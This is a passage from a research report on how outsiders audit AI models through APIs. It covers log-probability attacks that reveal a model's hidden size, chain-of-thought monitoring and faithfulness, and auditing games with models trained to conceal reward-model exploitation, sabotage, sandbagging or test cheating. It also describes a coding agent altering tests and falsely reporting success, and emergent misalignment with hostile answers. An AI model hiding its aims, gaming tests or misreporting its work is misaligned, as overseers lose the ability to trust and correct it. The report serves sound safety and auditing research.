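Real audits use more prompts and longer answers. With 25 prompts, answers of 50 tokens and an average of ten samples per prompt, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting alterations such as watermarking or quantisation, which stores the weights less precisely to save money. Gao and colleagues then checked 31 commercial endpoints (models offered by particular companies) that served four of Meta's open-weight Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven did not match the weights that Meta had published, and each audit cost less than a dollar. Some of these were as far from the original as a different model would have been. Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the nine companies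 tested, and its endpoints passed. The paper discloses this connection.

For Llama, the auditors could produce reference answers from the published weights at any time. A related method that *DiFR* (2025) summarises also requires the weights, because the auditor ranks each word from the API against the predictions of a copy running on her own machine. For a closed model, the only possible reference is answers that somebody saved before the change, so researchers need to start recording the model's answers to a fixed set of prompts when the study begins.

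Testing models continuously can be expensive. Chauvin and colleagues mention a public project that tested five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. In their own method, they repeatedly send "x", request one token, and record the log-probabilities of the most likely candidates. They average each token's log-probability over an earlier and a later period, then take the mean absolute difference between the two averages across tokens. They shuffle the measurements to see how large a difference chance alone would produce.

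In tests on five small open-weight models, a method that uses log-probabilities could detect a single step of fine-tuning. Hourly checks would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 for the test by Gao and colleagues. But the method works only where the API returns log-probabilities. On OpenRouter, a marketplace for model APIs, 23% of the reachable endpoints returned them.

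Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints for more than four months in 2025 and flagged 37 suspected changes. Thirty-four of these affected open-weight models, which customers might have expected to be stable because anyone can download the original. The others included changes to Grok 4 on xAI's own API and to GPT-4o on Microsoft's Azure. None of the 19 endpoints monitored at OpenAI itself triggered an alarm, which gives some support to its promise about snapshots, but the researchers set a high threshold to avoid false alarms and could have missed small changes.

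The researchers could not confirm what had happened in any of the 37 cases. When they asked four companies about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two declined to give details. The method also cannot distinguish new weights from new chips.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect model changes without log-probabilities. The method searches for prompts at which two tokens are tied for first place. At a low temperature, the choice between them is very sensitive to small changes in the model. If one token leads by 0.01 and the temperature is 0.01, the model picks it 73% of the time. If an update puts it 0.01 behind, the model picks it 27% of the time, and a modest number of samples will reveal the difference. The researchers found such prompts for most of the endpoints they tested and report costs 30 times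 lower than those of existing methods. The calculation depends on a low temperature, however, and GPT-6 Astra does not let users set one.

Fingerprinting addresses the related problem of identifying which model is answering. This matters most to customers of resellers, because some resellers pass off one model as another. In *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage*, Bo Chen (2026) describes an August 2026 test of a fingerprint that is unusually easy to obtain, the number of input tokens that an API reports for billing. Models divide text into tokens in different ways, so he sent 30 texts to two endpoints and compared the counts. If one endpoint always reported seven more tokens than the other, the two probably used the same tokenizer and the one with the higher count had a longer hidden prompt.

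The method correctly separated models of the same family from unrelated ones in all 12 pairs of endpoints. Chen then fixed his threshold and applied it to 12 new pairs, but rate limits, account restrictions and missing token counts left only six with usable data. Of those six, the method correctly rejected both unrelated pairs but recognised only two of the four related ones. In the two it missed, a pair of Qwen 3.8 models and a pair of DeepSeek V4 models, the difference in token counts varied from text to text. With four related pairs, the true detection rate could be anywhere between 15% and 85%. A steady difference in token counts is good evidence that two endpoints process text in the same way, but an irregular difference does not show that a provider has swapped the model.

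## Token probabilities and reasoning text withdrawn from APIs

The cheapest methods for detecting changes to a model depend on log-probabilities, which the newest closed models often don't return. Developers have also stopped returning the reasoning these models write before they answer. Researchers relied on both for work largely unrelated to detecting updates.

Log-probabilities are the natural way to measure calibration. A model is well calibrated if the answers it gives an 80% probability are right about 80% of the time. Log-probabilities let a researcher get the model's probability for an answer from one request per question. Without them, she can ask the model how confident it is, but that tests something else. She can also ask the same question 100 times and count how often each answer appears, which costs 100 times as much and still leaves a typical error of four percentage points.

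Token probabilities also help show whether a model has memorised a text. A researcher can send a passage from a novel and a close paraphrase of it, then check whether the model gives the original words much higher probabilities. This requires probabilities for text that the researcher supplies. OpenAI's API provided them through a combination of two settings until OpenAI blocked that combination in 2023. Researchers can still ask a model to continue the passage, but this misses memorised text that the model's safeguards stop it from repeating.

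A third use is to detect invented answers. Semantic entropy, one of the methods discussed in *What do your logits know?* (2026), groups a model's possible answers by meaning and measures how widely the probability is spread over the groups. If a question asks for a city and the probability is split among four of them, the model's answer is probably invented.

### How scores reveal the size of a model

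In March 2024, two teams used the same piece of linear algebra to show that log-probabilities also reveal facts about the model itself. Their papers were *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) and *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024).

Just before a model scores the possible next tokens, it has condensed the text so far into a list of *d* numbers, called the hidden vector. Each token has its own *d* fixed weights. The model multiplies the hidden numbers by these weights and adds up the results to get the token's score. In matrix form,

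z = W·h

where h is the hidden vector, W has one row of weights for each token, and z is the list of scores. The vocabulary is much larger than *d*. The smallest of Meta's first LLaMA models, for example, has 32,000 tokens and a *d* of 4,096.

Take a toy model with five tokens and *d* = 2:

| Token | Weights | Prompt A, h = (3, 1) | Prompt B, h = (1, 2) | Prompt C, h = (5, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
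| yes | 1, 0 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| no | 0, 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| maybe | 1, 1 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| cat | 2, −1 | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| rain | 1, −2 | 1 | −3 | 5 |

An outsider who can see the scores but not the weights or the hidden vectors will find that column C is exactly twice column A minus column B. This must happen because every pair of hidden numbers is some mix of (3, 1) and (1, 2), so every list of scores is the same mix of columns A and B. The model's lists of five scores therefore vary in only two independent ways, rather than the five possible in principle. However many prompts she sends, she will never find a third independent list, so she can conclude that *d* is 2.

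She can also fill in scores she hasn't seen. If she knows only that "yes" scores 5 and "no" scores 0 for prompt C, she can solve 3a + b = 5 and a + 2b = 0 to get a = 2 and b = −1, then calculate the other three scores. Finlayson and colleagues used this to reduce the number of API queries needed for each further list once they had collected the first *d*.

In a real model, rounding makes every new list differ slightly from any mix of the old ones, so both teams used singular value decomposition, a standard calculation that measures how much of the variation lies in each independent direction. The singular values drop sharply after the *d*th. On Pythia-1.4B, an open-weight model whose *d* is 2,048, Carlini and colleagues found the drop at 2,047.

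The scores don't fully determine the weights. Doubling every weight in the table W and halving every hidden vector would leave the scores unchanged, so an attacker can recover W only up to a transformation of this kind.

No commercial API the teams knew of returned full lists of scores. OpenAI's returned log-probabilities for the five most likely tokens. These are the scores minus a constant that is the same for every token. But the API also had an option called logit bias, which let customers add up to 100 to the scores of chosen tokens, for instance to favour certain words. A large bias *B* on four unlikely tokens lifts them into the top five, next to the token R that would normally have led. For each lifted token *i*,

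z_R − z_i = y_R − y_i + B

where z is an original score and y is a log-probability that the API returns. If B is 20, y_R is −15 and y_i is −1, token *i* normally scores 6 less than R. At four tokens per request, a vocabulary of 100,000 takes 25,000 requests for a single prompt.

### Costs, findings and the providers' response

Carlini and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google DeepMind, got OpenAI's permission before trying this on its models. OpenAI confirmed that the sizes they found were correct.

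| OpenAI model | Size of hidden vector | Cost of finding the size | Cost of the whole matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

For "Stealing Part of a Production Language Model", researchers extracted the projection matrix only for ada and babbage, to keep the other weights secure, and deleted the data afterwards. OpenAI asked them not to publish the size of the GPT-3.5 models, which were still in use.

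Finlayson and colleagues did publish an estimate of the width of a slightly later version of GPT-3.5 Turbo. They collected nearly 6,000 full outputs in February 2024 and said such an estimate would cost less than $1,000. The drop that indicates width came between 4,600 and 4,650, but they settled on 4,096 because developers usually choose powers of two and faulty responses would have inflated the count. Explaining the gap would take about 500 faulty responses, so 4,096 is an informed guess. Known models of that width have around 7 billion parameters, although GPT-3.5 Turbo could have had many more if it used only some of them for each token.

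For researchers, the more important result was that the set of score lists a model can produce works as a signature for auditing it. If a model's answers change but its new lists are still mixes of the old ones, the final layer is unchanged, and the likely cause is a new hidden prompt or a partial retraining. If the new lists no longer fit, the provider has probably retrained the whole model. Outsiders could not make this distinction when GPT-4 changed in 2023. Finlayson and colleagues tested the idea on copies of a small Pythia model saved at different points in training, and an output fitted only the copy that had produced it.

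Carlini and colleagues warned the affected companies in December 2023. Google changed its API after the usual 90 days, and OpenAI followed on March 3, 2024, according to the web version of *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024). Both companies restricted requests that combine logit bias with log-probabilities. Anthropic had never offered logit bias and was not vulnerable. The restriction did not rule out the attack, but the best method Carlini and colleagues found without log-probabilities needs about 15 times as many requests.

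This was a fairly narrow fix, and most research on calibration could continue. The restrictions on reasoning models were much wider. By July 2025, Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, listed log-probabilities, logit bias and temperature as unsupported for OpenAI's reasoning models. The 2024 attack can't fully explain this, because removing logit bias alone would have stopped the attack. The reason may partly be that log-probabilities are less informative in a reasoning model. Such a model has usually settled on an answer in its reasoning before it writes the answer out, so it may give that answer a probability near 100% even if a second attempt would produce a different one.

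Google's support for log-probabilities varied by interface. A reply in *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs*, a thread on Google's developer forum, said that Gemini's OpenAI-compatible interface did not yet support them.

Where APIs do return token probabilities, they still reveal a little about the model, though the methods described here come nowhere near copying it. Zhang, Rando and colleagues, in *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, needed one request to infer that GPT-4 computed its scores in a 32-bit number format and GPT-4o in a 16-bit one. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to get past the final layer. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) gets only slightly further, using the shape of the recovered data to detect a bottleneck in a layer just below the last one.

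### Why safety researchers want the reasoning

A reasoning model may write a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens before it answers, and this text can contain things that the answer leaves out. For example, a coding agent that can't find the fault in a program might write in its reasoning that it will change the test instead, and then report to the user that all tests pass. Anyone who reads the reasoning can catch this at once, but someone who has only the report would have to inspect the code.

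Monitoring of this kind works only if the written reasoning is faithful, meaning that it reflects what led to the answer. Researchers usually test this by planting a hint in the prompt. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) rearranged the worked examples in multiple-choice prompts so that the right answer was always (A). GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then chose (A) more often on new questions and got more of them wrong, but their explanations gave other reasons and did not mention the pattern. The largest fall in accuracy, 36%, came from a different hint, where the prompt suggested an answer.

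Those models explained themselves only because the prompt told them to. Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) repeated the test on models trained to reason at length, using six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time, and R1, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, did so 39% of the time. So a monitor that reads the reasoning will catch some bad intentions and miss others. One counterargument is that a model can easily use a hint without thinking about it, but would find it hard to carry out a complicated plan to deceive someone without writing any of it down.

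Other tests alter the reasoning text. A researcher cuts it off halfway or inserts a mistake, then lets the model continue to an answer. If the answer never changes, the model probably didn't depend on that text.

### From hidden reasoning to summaries

When OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it hid the model's reasoning and showed ChatGPT users a model-written summary instead. Its stated reasons included user experience, competitive advantage and the wish to monitor the reasoning. OpenAI argued that reasoning is useful for monitoring only if the developer has not trained the model to make it look acceptable. Without that training, the reasoning may contain offensive or harmful passages, which OpenAI did not want to show users. OpenAI conceded that the decision had disadvantages.

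Anthropic withdrew access to its models' full reasoning text in steps. Claude Sonnet 3.7 returned its full reasoning through the API. With the Claude 4 models, Anthropic moved to summaries and told the few customers who needed the full text to contact its sales team. Up to Claude Opus 4.6, the first lines were more detailed than the rest. Anthropic's *Thinking* now states that no display setting returns the raw text. Newer models omit even the summary unless the customer asks for it, and prompting the model to repeat its reasoning in the answer may result in a refusal.

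OpenAI's API reports the exact number of reasoning tokens, for which it charges, but does not return their raw text. Customers can request a summary, though they may have to verify their organisation first, according to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*. In a longer conversation, a customer's program can pass earlier reasoning back to the model as an encrypted item, which OpenAI says the customer cannot read. Google has also stopped returning reasoning as plain text, according to *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues, 2026).

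These academics recovered hidden reasoning from all three companies' models in 2026. Anthropic has since introduced stricter checks on its newer models, and other researchers may no longer be able to repeat the result.

### What outsiders can still test

Researchers who see only summaries of a model's reasoning can measure how often a hint changes its answers, but not how often the full reasoning mentions the hint. Suppose a team asks a closed model 100 questions, first plain and then with a hint at a wrong answer, and the hint changes 50 answers. The summaries mention the hint in 10 of those 50 cases. Even if the summariser never invents a mention, it may leave some out, so the full reasoning could mention the hint in anywhere from 10 to 50 cases, a faithfulness rate of 20% to 100%. In Anthropic's API, a different model writes the summary, so the team would partly be testing that model.

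A summary that describes a plan to cheat is still a good reason to look closer, but a clean summary is only weak evidence that the model did nothing wrong, and sometimes the API returns no summary at all. In *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a reply called missing summaries for o3 "known and expected" under some conditions, particularly when the request gave the model tools. This is a problem for safety research because a model with tools can do more harm than one that only produces text. In another thread, *'concise' reasoning summary returns null since March 27*, a respondent reproduced a fault that left summaries empty for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 at one of the three summary settings. An empty summary is therefore not evidence that the model did nothing suspicious.

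Researchers can test whether reasoning affects a model's behavior by switching it off, even if they can't read it. If the model gives harmful advice more often with reasoning than without it, the reasoning plays some part. Claude Sonnet 5 allows this comparison, but Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra don't, so researchers can only compare lower and higher levels of effort on those models. They can also check whether a model uses more reasoning tokens when, for example, the user's instructions conflict with the model's rules, but longer reasoning could mean careful thought or elaborate excuses.

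Researchers cannot run experiments that edit the reasoning through Anthropic's API, because it requires programs to return reasoning blocks exactly as they received them. For some accounts and models, the API now also returns an error if anything before a block has changed, such as the system prompt, so researchers cannot keep the reasoning and change the instruction that led to it. They can drop the affected blocks and send the request anyway, but then the model's input no longer includes the reasoning they wanted to study. Since the 4.6 generation, Claude models have also rejected requests in which the customer writes the beginning of the answer, a common way to make a model answer before it has finished reasoning.

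Researchers who need this control use open-weight models. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) measured how much each sentence mattered in the reasoning of a small model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's output. The team replaced a sentence with one of a different meaning, let the model continue from there 100 times, and compared the final answers with those it gave after the original sentence. The method doesn't require access to activations or gradients, so a closed API could support it if it returned the reasoning and accepted an edited copy.

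Researchers no longer need to own large computers for such work. Companies that host open-weight models can return the models' reasoning, and Cerebras lets customers choose its format. OpenAI itself publishes open-weight reasoning models called gpt-oss. Their raw reasoning is meant for "analysis and safety research", according to OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*.

It is uncertain how far the results carry over to closed models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and R1 differed by 14 points on the same hints, and developers train their models in different ways. Researchers can use an open-weight model to show that unfaithful reasoning exists and how to measure it, but only OpenAI, or someone it gives access to, can directly measure the rate for GPT-6 Astra.

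### Weighing the developers' grounds

Developers' strongest reason for withholding reasoning text is that rivals could use it to copy their models. Reasoning text is excellent training material because it shows each step of a solution, and a small amount can be enough. Muennighoff and colleagues (2025), whom Panfilov and colleagues cite on this point, trained an open-weight model on 1,000 problems with reasoning taken from a Google model, and it beat an early version of o1 on competition mathematics. Developers also forbid such copying in their contracts, but a ban is hard to enforce against a company in another country. Limiting the quantity of reasoning text would not help either, because a decent study of faithfulness needs about as many examples as Muennighoff and colleagues used. A developer could distinguish research from copying only by knowing who was asking.

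The case for withdrawing log-probabilities is much weaker. Finlayson and colleagues acknowledge that full lists of scores help a rival train an imitation, but APIs only ever returned the top few. Log-probabilities can also leak a model's width, but Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences of learning its last layer. They proposed several defences that would have restricted researchers less than a general withdrawal, such as replacing logit bias with a list of forbidden tokens. Finlayson and colleagues argued that providers should keep the leak, because customers gain more from being able to check a model than providers lose.

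Developers have fair safety reasons to hide a model's reasoning from ordinary users, but these reasons don't justify hiding it from researchers. A model may work through dangerous details in its reasoning and then refuse to give them in its answer. OpenAI also argues, reasonably, that if millions of people read the reasoning, the company would be under pressure to train it to look good, which would make it less informative for everyone who monitors or studies the model. For gpt-oss, OpenAI advises developers not to show raw reasoning to end users but makes it available to people who study the model. It does not make this distinction for its closed models, although they are more capable and more people use them.

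Withholding reasoning text and log-probabilities can protect privacy in some settings. Reasoning text can include personal data and passwords from the material a model processes. *What do your logits know?* found that a moderately large set of top log-probabilities revealed details of an image that were irrelevant to the question asked. Such leaks are a danger when the person who sees the output did not supply the data. Researchers who write their own test questions usually supplied the data themselves, so the restriction protects little in their case.

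These reasons justify withholding raw reasoning from the general public better than they justify withholding it from researchers whom a developer could identify and bind by contract. Vetting researchers takes staff time, and the text could still leak. Anthropic offered to discuss access to full reasoning with customers of its Claude 4 models, which suggests that it once considered that risk manageable, at least for a few. But it directed them to its sales team, which seems poorly suited to handling requests for safety research.

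## An audit experiment that compared API access with full access

Besides raw reasoning, a developer could contractually give outsiders access to a model's weights and activations, or to its training records. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argued that audits (structured examinations of a system for risks) need both. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic ran an experiment directly relevant to this argument, in which several teams searched one model for a planted flaw and one team had only API access.

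### What weights and records add

An auditor who sees only a model's inputs and outputs has to guess which inputs matter. She cannot try every possible prompt, so she may miss a failure that only an unusual one triggers. A developer who knows her test questions can also train the model to behave well on them without fixing the underlying fault.

Gradient-based search finds harmful prompts much faster than trial and error. Casper and colleagues point out that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from running such a search on an open-weight model and then trying the resulting prompts on the closed models. Academics could therefore get part of the benefit of gradients without the developer's help. An auditor with the weights can also alter activations directly, to test states of the model that no one has found a prompt for, or fine-tune the model to see whether it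 has a dormant dangerous ability.

Their example of what access to internals could add concerns sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. An auditor might worry that a model answers conservatives and liberals differently. With prompts alone, she could only collect examples in which it seems not to. If she also trained a classifier on the model's activations and it failed to distinguish the two kinds of user, she would have better evidence that the model doesn't adapt to the user's politics. This evidence would still depend on the quality of the classifier, since a weak one would fail even if the model did adapt.

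Casper and colleagues use "outside-the-box access" to mean access to a model's training data, code and documentation, and to the developer's own test results. Researchers with access to widely used training datasets have found hateful text and images of child abuse that others had overlooked. An auditor can see from internal test results what the developer has already tested, and details of how the developer fixed a problem help her judge whether the fix was thorough enough.

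*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) is more favourable to black-box access, which it treats as the minimum for an informative audit. It counts as an advantage that the results reflect how the system behaves in practice. That is a good reason to test the product people use, but it is less persuasive for hidden flaws, which may never appear during the test. *AI Integrity* (2026), a report on backdoors (behaviours that a secret trigger switches on), concludes that black-box tests alone are unlikely to uncover some of them and recommends combining white-box tests with audits of the training data.

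### A model trained to hide its aim

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, March 2025) describes the Anthropic experiment, which used a flaw that could arise in ordinary training. Developers often train a chatbot using a reward model, a second model that scores answers as a substitute for human judgement. If the reward model has a bias, such as giving higher scores to answers that end with a film recommendation, the chatbot can get high scores by exploiting it, whether or not this helps the user.

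Marks and colleagues built a model that deliberately exploited such biases. They first trained it on invented documents that described 52 of them, then trained it to exploit most of the biases in its answers and to hide that it was doing so. They left a few out of the second stage to test whether the model would also exploit biases it had not practised, which would show that it had learned a general aim.

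Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three had the weights and the training data, and all three found the hidden objective. They used interpretability tools, searches of the training data and attacks on the model's behaviour. The fourth team had only API access and did not find it.

This result fits the argument of Casper and colleagues, but it is thin evidence. If access had made no difference and one team was going to fail anyway, there was a one in four chance that it would be the API-only team. The teams may also have differed in skill. And since the API-only team lacked both the weights and the training data, the comparison can't separate the value of the weights from the value of the data. The data may have been unusually helpful here, because it contained documents that described the planted biases. A team that noticed an odd habit could search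 for it and find an explanation. The training data of a commercial model is unlikely to contain such documents.

Human teams can't play the game twice, because they know the answer afterwards, so Anthropic had AI agents play it. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that a single agent with chat, data analysis and interpretability tools solved the game 13% of the time, and a system that ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings solved it 42% of the time. Interpretability tools and a search tool for the training data were both key to solving it. This supports the view that full access helped the human teams, though Anthropic had used the same game while developing the agents, which may have inflated the scores.

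Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the model on Meta's open-weight Llama 3.3 70B so that anyone can study it. Their copy also exploited the biases they had held back. They then tried two black-box techniques that had worked on the original. In the first, the model writes the user's next message instead of its own. In the second, it continues a plain text about an assistant with strange habits and must fill in their "root cause". Marks and colleagues had obtained information about the biases in 1.2% of samples with the first technique and 11.4% with the second. At those rates, about 100 samples of the first or ten of the second would give a 70% chance of obtaining such information at least once. On the copy, both techniques failed almost completely after the training in concealment.

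The replication also used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into features that people may be able to interpret. One feature looked promising because it became active when the model exploited a bias, but it also responded to chemistry terms and other technical text. Sheshadri and colleagues did not run an auditing game on the replicated model, so they don't know whether an auditor would have understood what the feature meant.

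### Black-box tools against white-box tools

Later experiments used more models and compared the tools directly. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three kinds of model to use secret knowledge but deny having it. One gave hints about a secret word without saying it, another followed an encoded instruction in the prompt, and the third answered questions as if the user were a woman (or, in a second version, a man). A smaller language model acted as the auditor and tried to guess the secret.

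When the auditor's questions asked for the secret directly, the best technique was prefilling, in which the auditor writes the start of the model's answer, for example "My secret is:", and lets the model continue. Prefilling and a variant in which the model writes the user's lines succeeded more than 90% of the time for the encoded instruction and the user's gender. White-box tools also helped with these two secrets, but less than prefilling did. Almost nothing worked well for the secret word. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse a direct question without recalling the secret, so its activations don't contain it. White-box tools did better on ordinary questions that made the model use what it knew.

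The way researchers plant a secret can also distort the comparison. *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025) reported that the secret word "smile" was clear in the middle layers of a model that never wrote it. In an earlier draft of their own study, Cywiński and colleagues also got very good white-box results for the secret word, but they later judged these unrealistic. The training data had been almost entirely about the secret, so the model's activations were always biased towards it. For the final version, they added at least ten times as many unrelated examples.

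For the largest comparison, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built *AuditBench*, a set of 56 models with planted behaviours. The 14 behaviours included flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests and cheating on programming tests. The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on example conversations or on documents describing it, and then trained the models not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with ordinary chat plus one extra tool, and a run counted as a success if any of the agent's ten guesses was right.

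| Tool added to ordinary chat | Kind of access | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Black-box | 35.5% |
| Reports from Petri, an automated tester | Black-box | 30.9% |
| Text completion, with many generated prompts | Black-box | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's lines, with many generated prompts | Black-box | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with many generated prompts | Black-box | 51.6% |
| Steering activations towards honesty | White-box | 22.3% |

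In the three most successful set-ups, a second language model wrote a varied batch of prompts and ran them all. When the agent had to use the same techniques by hand, its success rate was no better than with ordinary chat. The agent never tried text completion in two-thirds of the runs that offered it. The five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, which had learned the behaviour from documents and had only the weaker training against confession. On models with the stronger training, white-box tools lowered the success rate by three to four percentage points. No tool of either kind helped much on the hardest group.

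Black-box tools did better than white-box tools, even though the test seemed likely to favour white-box ones because narrow fine-tuning leaves traces in a model's activations that are easier to read than those of a flaw that arises naturally. However, all the main results come from one base model and from an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly small model.

Academics who depend on commercial APIs may be unable to use the three winning techniques, which require control over the exact text that the model receives, including the markers that separate the user's words from the model's. An API that accepts only chat messages and adds the markers itself does not give customers that control, and recent Claude models reject prefilled answers. These studies call a technique black-box if it doesn't require access to the model's internals, even if no frontier developer would let customers use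 the technique. The access that an ordinary chat API gives a researcher is closer to the first row of the table than to the third, though she can generate large batches of varied questions.

The same problem affects *Localize-and-Detect* (2026), which tested ways to identify the sabotaged task in a model's training data. A score based on token probabilities ranked the sabotaged task in the top three for 73 of 108 models, while two measures based on the models' internals did so for 25 and 29. The study calls its method black-box, but the method needs token probabilities, which GPT-6 Astra does not return. The internal measures ranked every sabotaged task in the top three when the auditor could compare the model with clean models fine-tuned in the same way, but an outside auditor will seldom have those clean models.

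### Proving that a behaviour exists, or that it doesn't

Black-box tests can prove that a behaviour exists. A single recorded answer may be enough, and statistics can establish subtler patterns. In *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models*, Arbabi and Kerschbaum (2026) looked for rules that a company had built into its model to suit its own interests. They asked one model and several models from other companies the same questions, and measured how far the first model's answers differed in meaning from the rest. For DeepSeek's R1, they used 100 questions on topics sensitive in China and included both DeepSeek's own service and a copy hosted by Amazon, which can help separate the model's behaviour from the service's. The method can't detect a bias that all the models share.

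Black-box tests can't prove that a behaviour is absent. If a model passes *n* randomly chosen tests without a failure, the highest failure rate *p* still compatible with that result, at 95% confidence, satisfies

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

which gives p ≈ 3/n. After 3,000 clean answers, an auditor can say that the model fails on fewer than about one in 1,000 prompts of the kind she tested. She can say nothing about prompts of another kind. Suppose a backdoor opens only when two particular tokens appear together, in a model with a vocabulary of 100,000. There are 10 billion ordered pairs, and at 10,000 tests an hour it would take more than a century to try them all. One of the AuditBench models gave unfailingly positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaved normally with everyone else, so an auditor who never claimed to work at Anthropic would have seen nothing wrong.

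A clean audit result is even weaker evidence if the model may be concealing its behaviour. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, report that a person working with an automated auditing agent identified all three models that Anthropic had trained to sabotage the company, and raised no false alarms about two harmless ones. But Anthropic had not trained the three models to hide the sabotage. In an auditing game by Taylor and colleagues (2025), which Sheshadri and colleagues summarise, black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests of their abilities.

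White-box access could in principle do better, because someone who fully understood a model's computations could rule out a behaviour. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have achieved this only for simple tasks. A search of a frontier model's internals that finds nothing also leaves open whether the model has the behaviour.

Access to internals also helps only if the tools for reading them work and the auditor can interpret the results. In AuditBench, a sparse autoencoder found features related to the format of programming contests in the model that cheated on programming tests. Despite this strong clue, the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. Steering a model towards honesty made it report faults it didn't have, which led the agent to follow false leads. *How to train your model organism* (2026) found that the value of white-box tools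 depended on the planted bias. All three tools it tested helped to uncover racial bias, but steering made age bias harder to find.

Better tools could change the ranking. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) describes a small set of extra weights trained to make a model report behaviours it has learned. An agent using such an adapter beat every earlier white-box and black-box tool on AuditBench. An auditor has to attach the adapter to the model, which a text-only API does not allow. The early results favouring black-box tools are therefore a weak argument for limiting academics to API access. Those results reflect the tools of 2025 and early 2026, and academics can't develop better ones for frontier models whose internals they can't access.

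### Running an outsider's code on the developer's servers

Developers worry that deeper access would leak their weights or trade secrets. Casper and colleagues reply that an outsider can study a model's internals without taking a copy, through what they call de facto white-box access. A researcher sends a program to the developer's servers, where it runs on the real model, and only the results come back. To test a lie-detection probe, for example, she might send 1,000 true and false statements with the code for training the probe. The developer could return the probe's accuracy without releasing the activations.

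In one version of this design, the developer first gives the researcher a mock model and mock data in the same format as the real ones. She has full access to both, so she can write and debug her code before the developer runs it on the real model. This lets her run flexible experiments without direct access to the weights. However, she has to trust that the developer ran her code on the right model and returned the true results. The developer also sees her test in advance.

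The hard part is deciding which results are safe to return. Within a layer, the model multiplies a list of numbers *x* by a matrix of weights *W* to get a new list *y*:

y = W·x

If *x* has 4,096 numbers, 4,096 independent pairs of *x* and *y* are enough to calculate *W* exactly. The model produces one pair for every token it reads, so a text of a few thousand words could reveal the whole matrix. Carlini and colleagues' attack on OpenAI's models recovered a final layer, up to a transformation, from much less. By contrast, Casper and colleagues think that handing over a small subset of the weights is unlikely to be dangerous. They suggest letting the developer object to a particular request and having someone adjudicate. They concede that nobody yet knows how to design an interface that is comprehensive, flexible and secure.

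Casper and colleagues also propose secure rooms on the developer's premises, where auditors could work with the full model under confidentiality agreements. The International Atomic Energy Agency has more than 300 inspectors who inspect nuclear facilities on site, and financial auditors routinely see their clients' secrets. Casper and colleagues add that a developer's own employees may be a greater risk than auditors, since AI companies regularly hire from one another. This argument is convincing for a few professional auditors but less so for academic research, because a company can't host hundreds of university groups and a confidentiality agreement may stop scientists from publishing their methods.

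Academics have had little chance to try any of this on a frontier model. Casper and colleagues wrote in 2024 that publicly known outside audits of the leading models had involved black-box access and at most limited documentation. In October 2025, Cywiński and colleagues still described black-box access as the norm for outsiders testing unreleased models. Casper and colleagues cite OpenAI's fine-tuning API as their commercial example of remote access, but OpenAI is now closing it. The National Deep Inference Fabric shows that much of the engineering for remote access exists, but it serves open-weight models, so it has no secret weights to protect.

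## Emergent misalignment, found through a fine-tuning API

Before OpenAI began to close its fine-tuning API, outside researchers used it to discover a failure in a frontier model that apparently nobody had predicted. In February 2025, researchers from Truthful AI (a research organisation in Berkeley) and several other institutions reported that after they trained GPT-4o to write insecure code, it started to give harmful or hostile answers on unrelated subjects. They called this emergent misalignment. OpenAI had supported the work with free credits. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) published a longer account, *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, in Nature.

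### Training GPT-4o on flawed code

The training data consisted of 6,000 programming requests, each answered only with code that had a security flaw. The users had not asked for a flaw, and the answers did not mention one. In one example, a user asks for a function that copies a file, and the code also gives everyone on the computer permission to change the copy. After training, GPT-4o wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on similar requests it had not seen.

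The researchers then asked the model eight open-ended questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. In some answers, the model praised Nazi ideology or said that AI should enslave humans. In one, it suggested that a user who was fed up with her husband hire a hitman.

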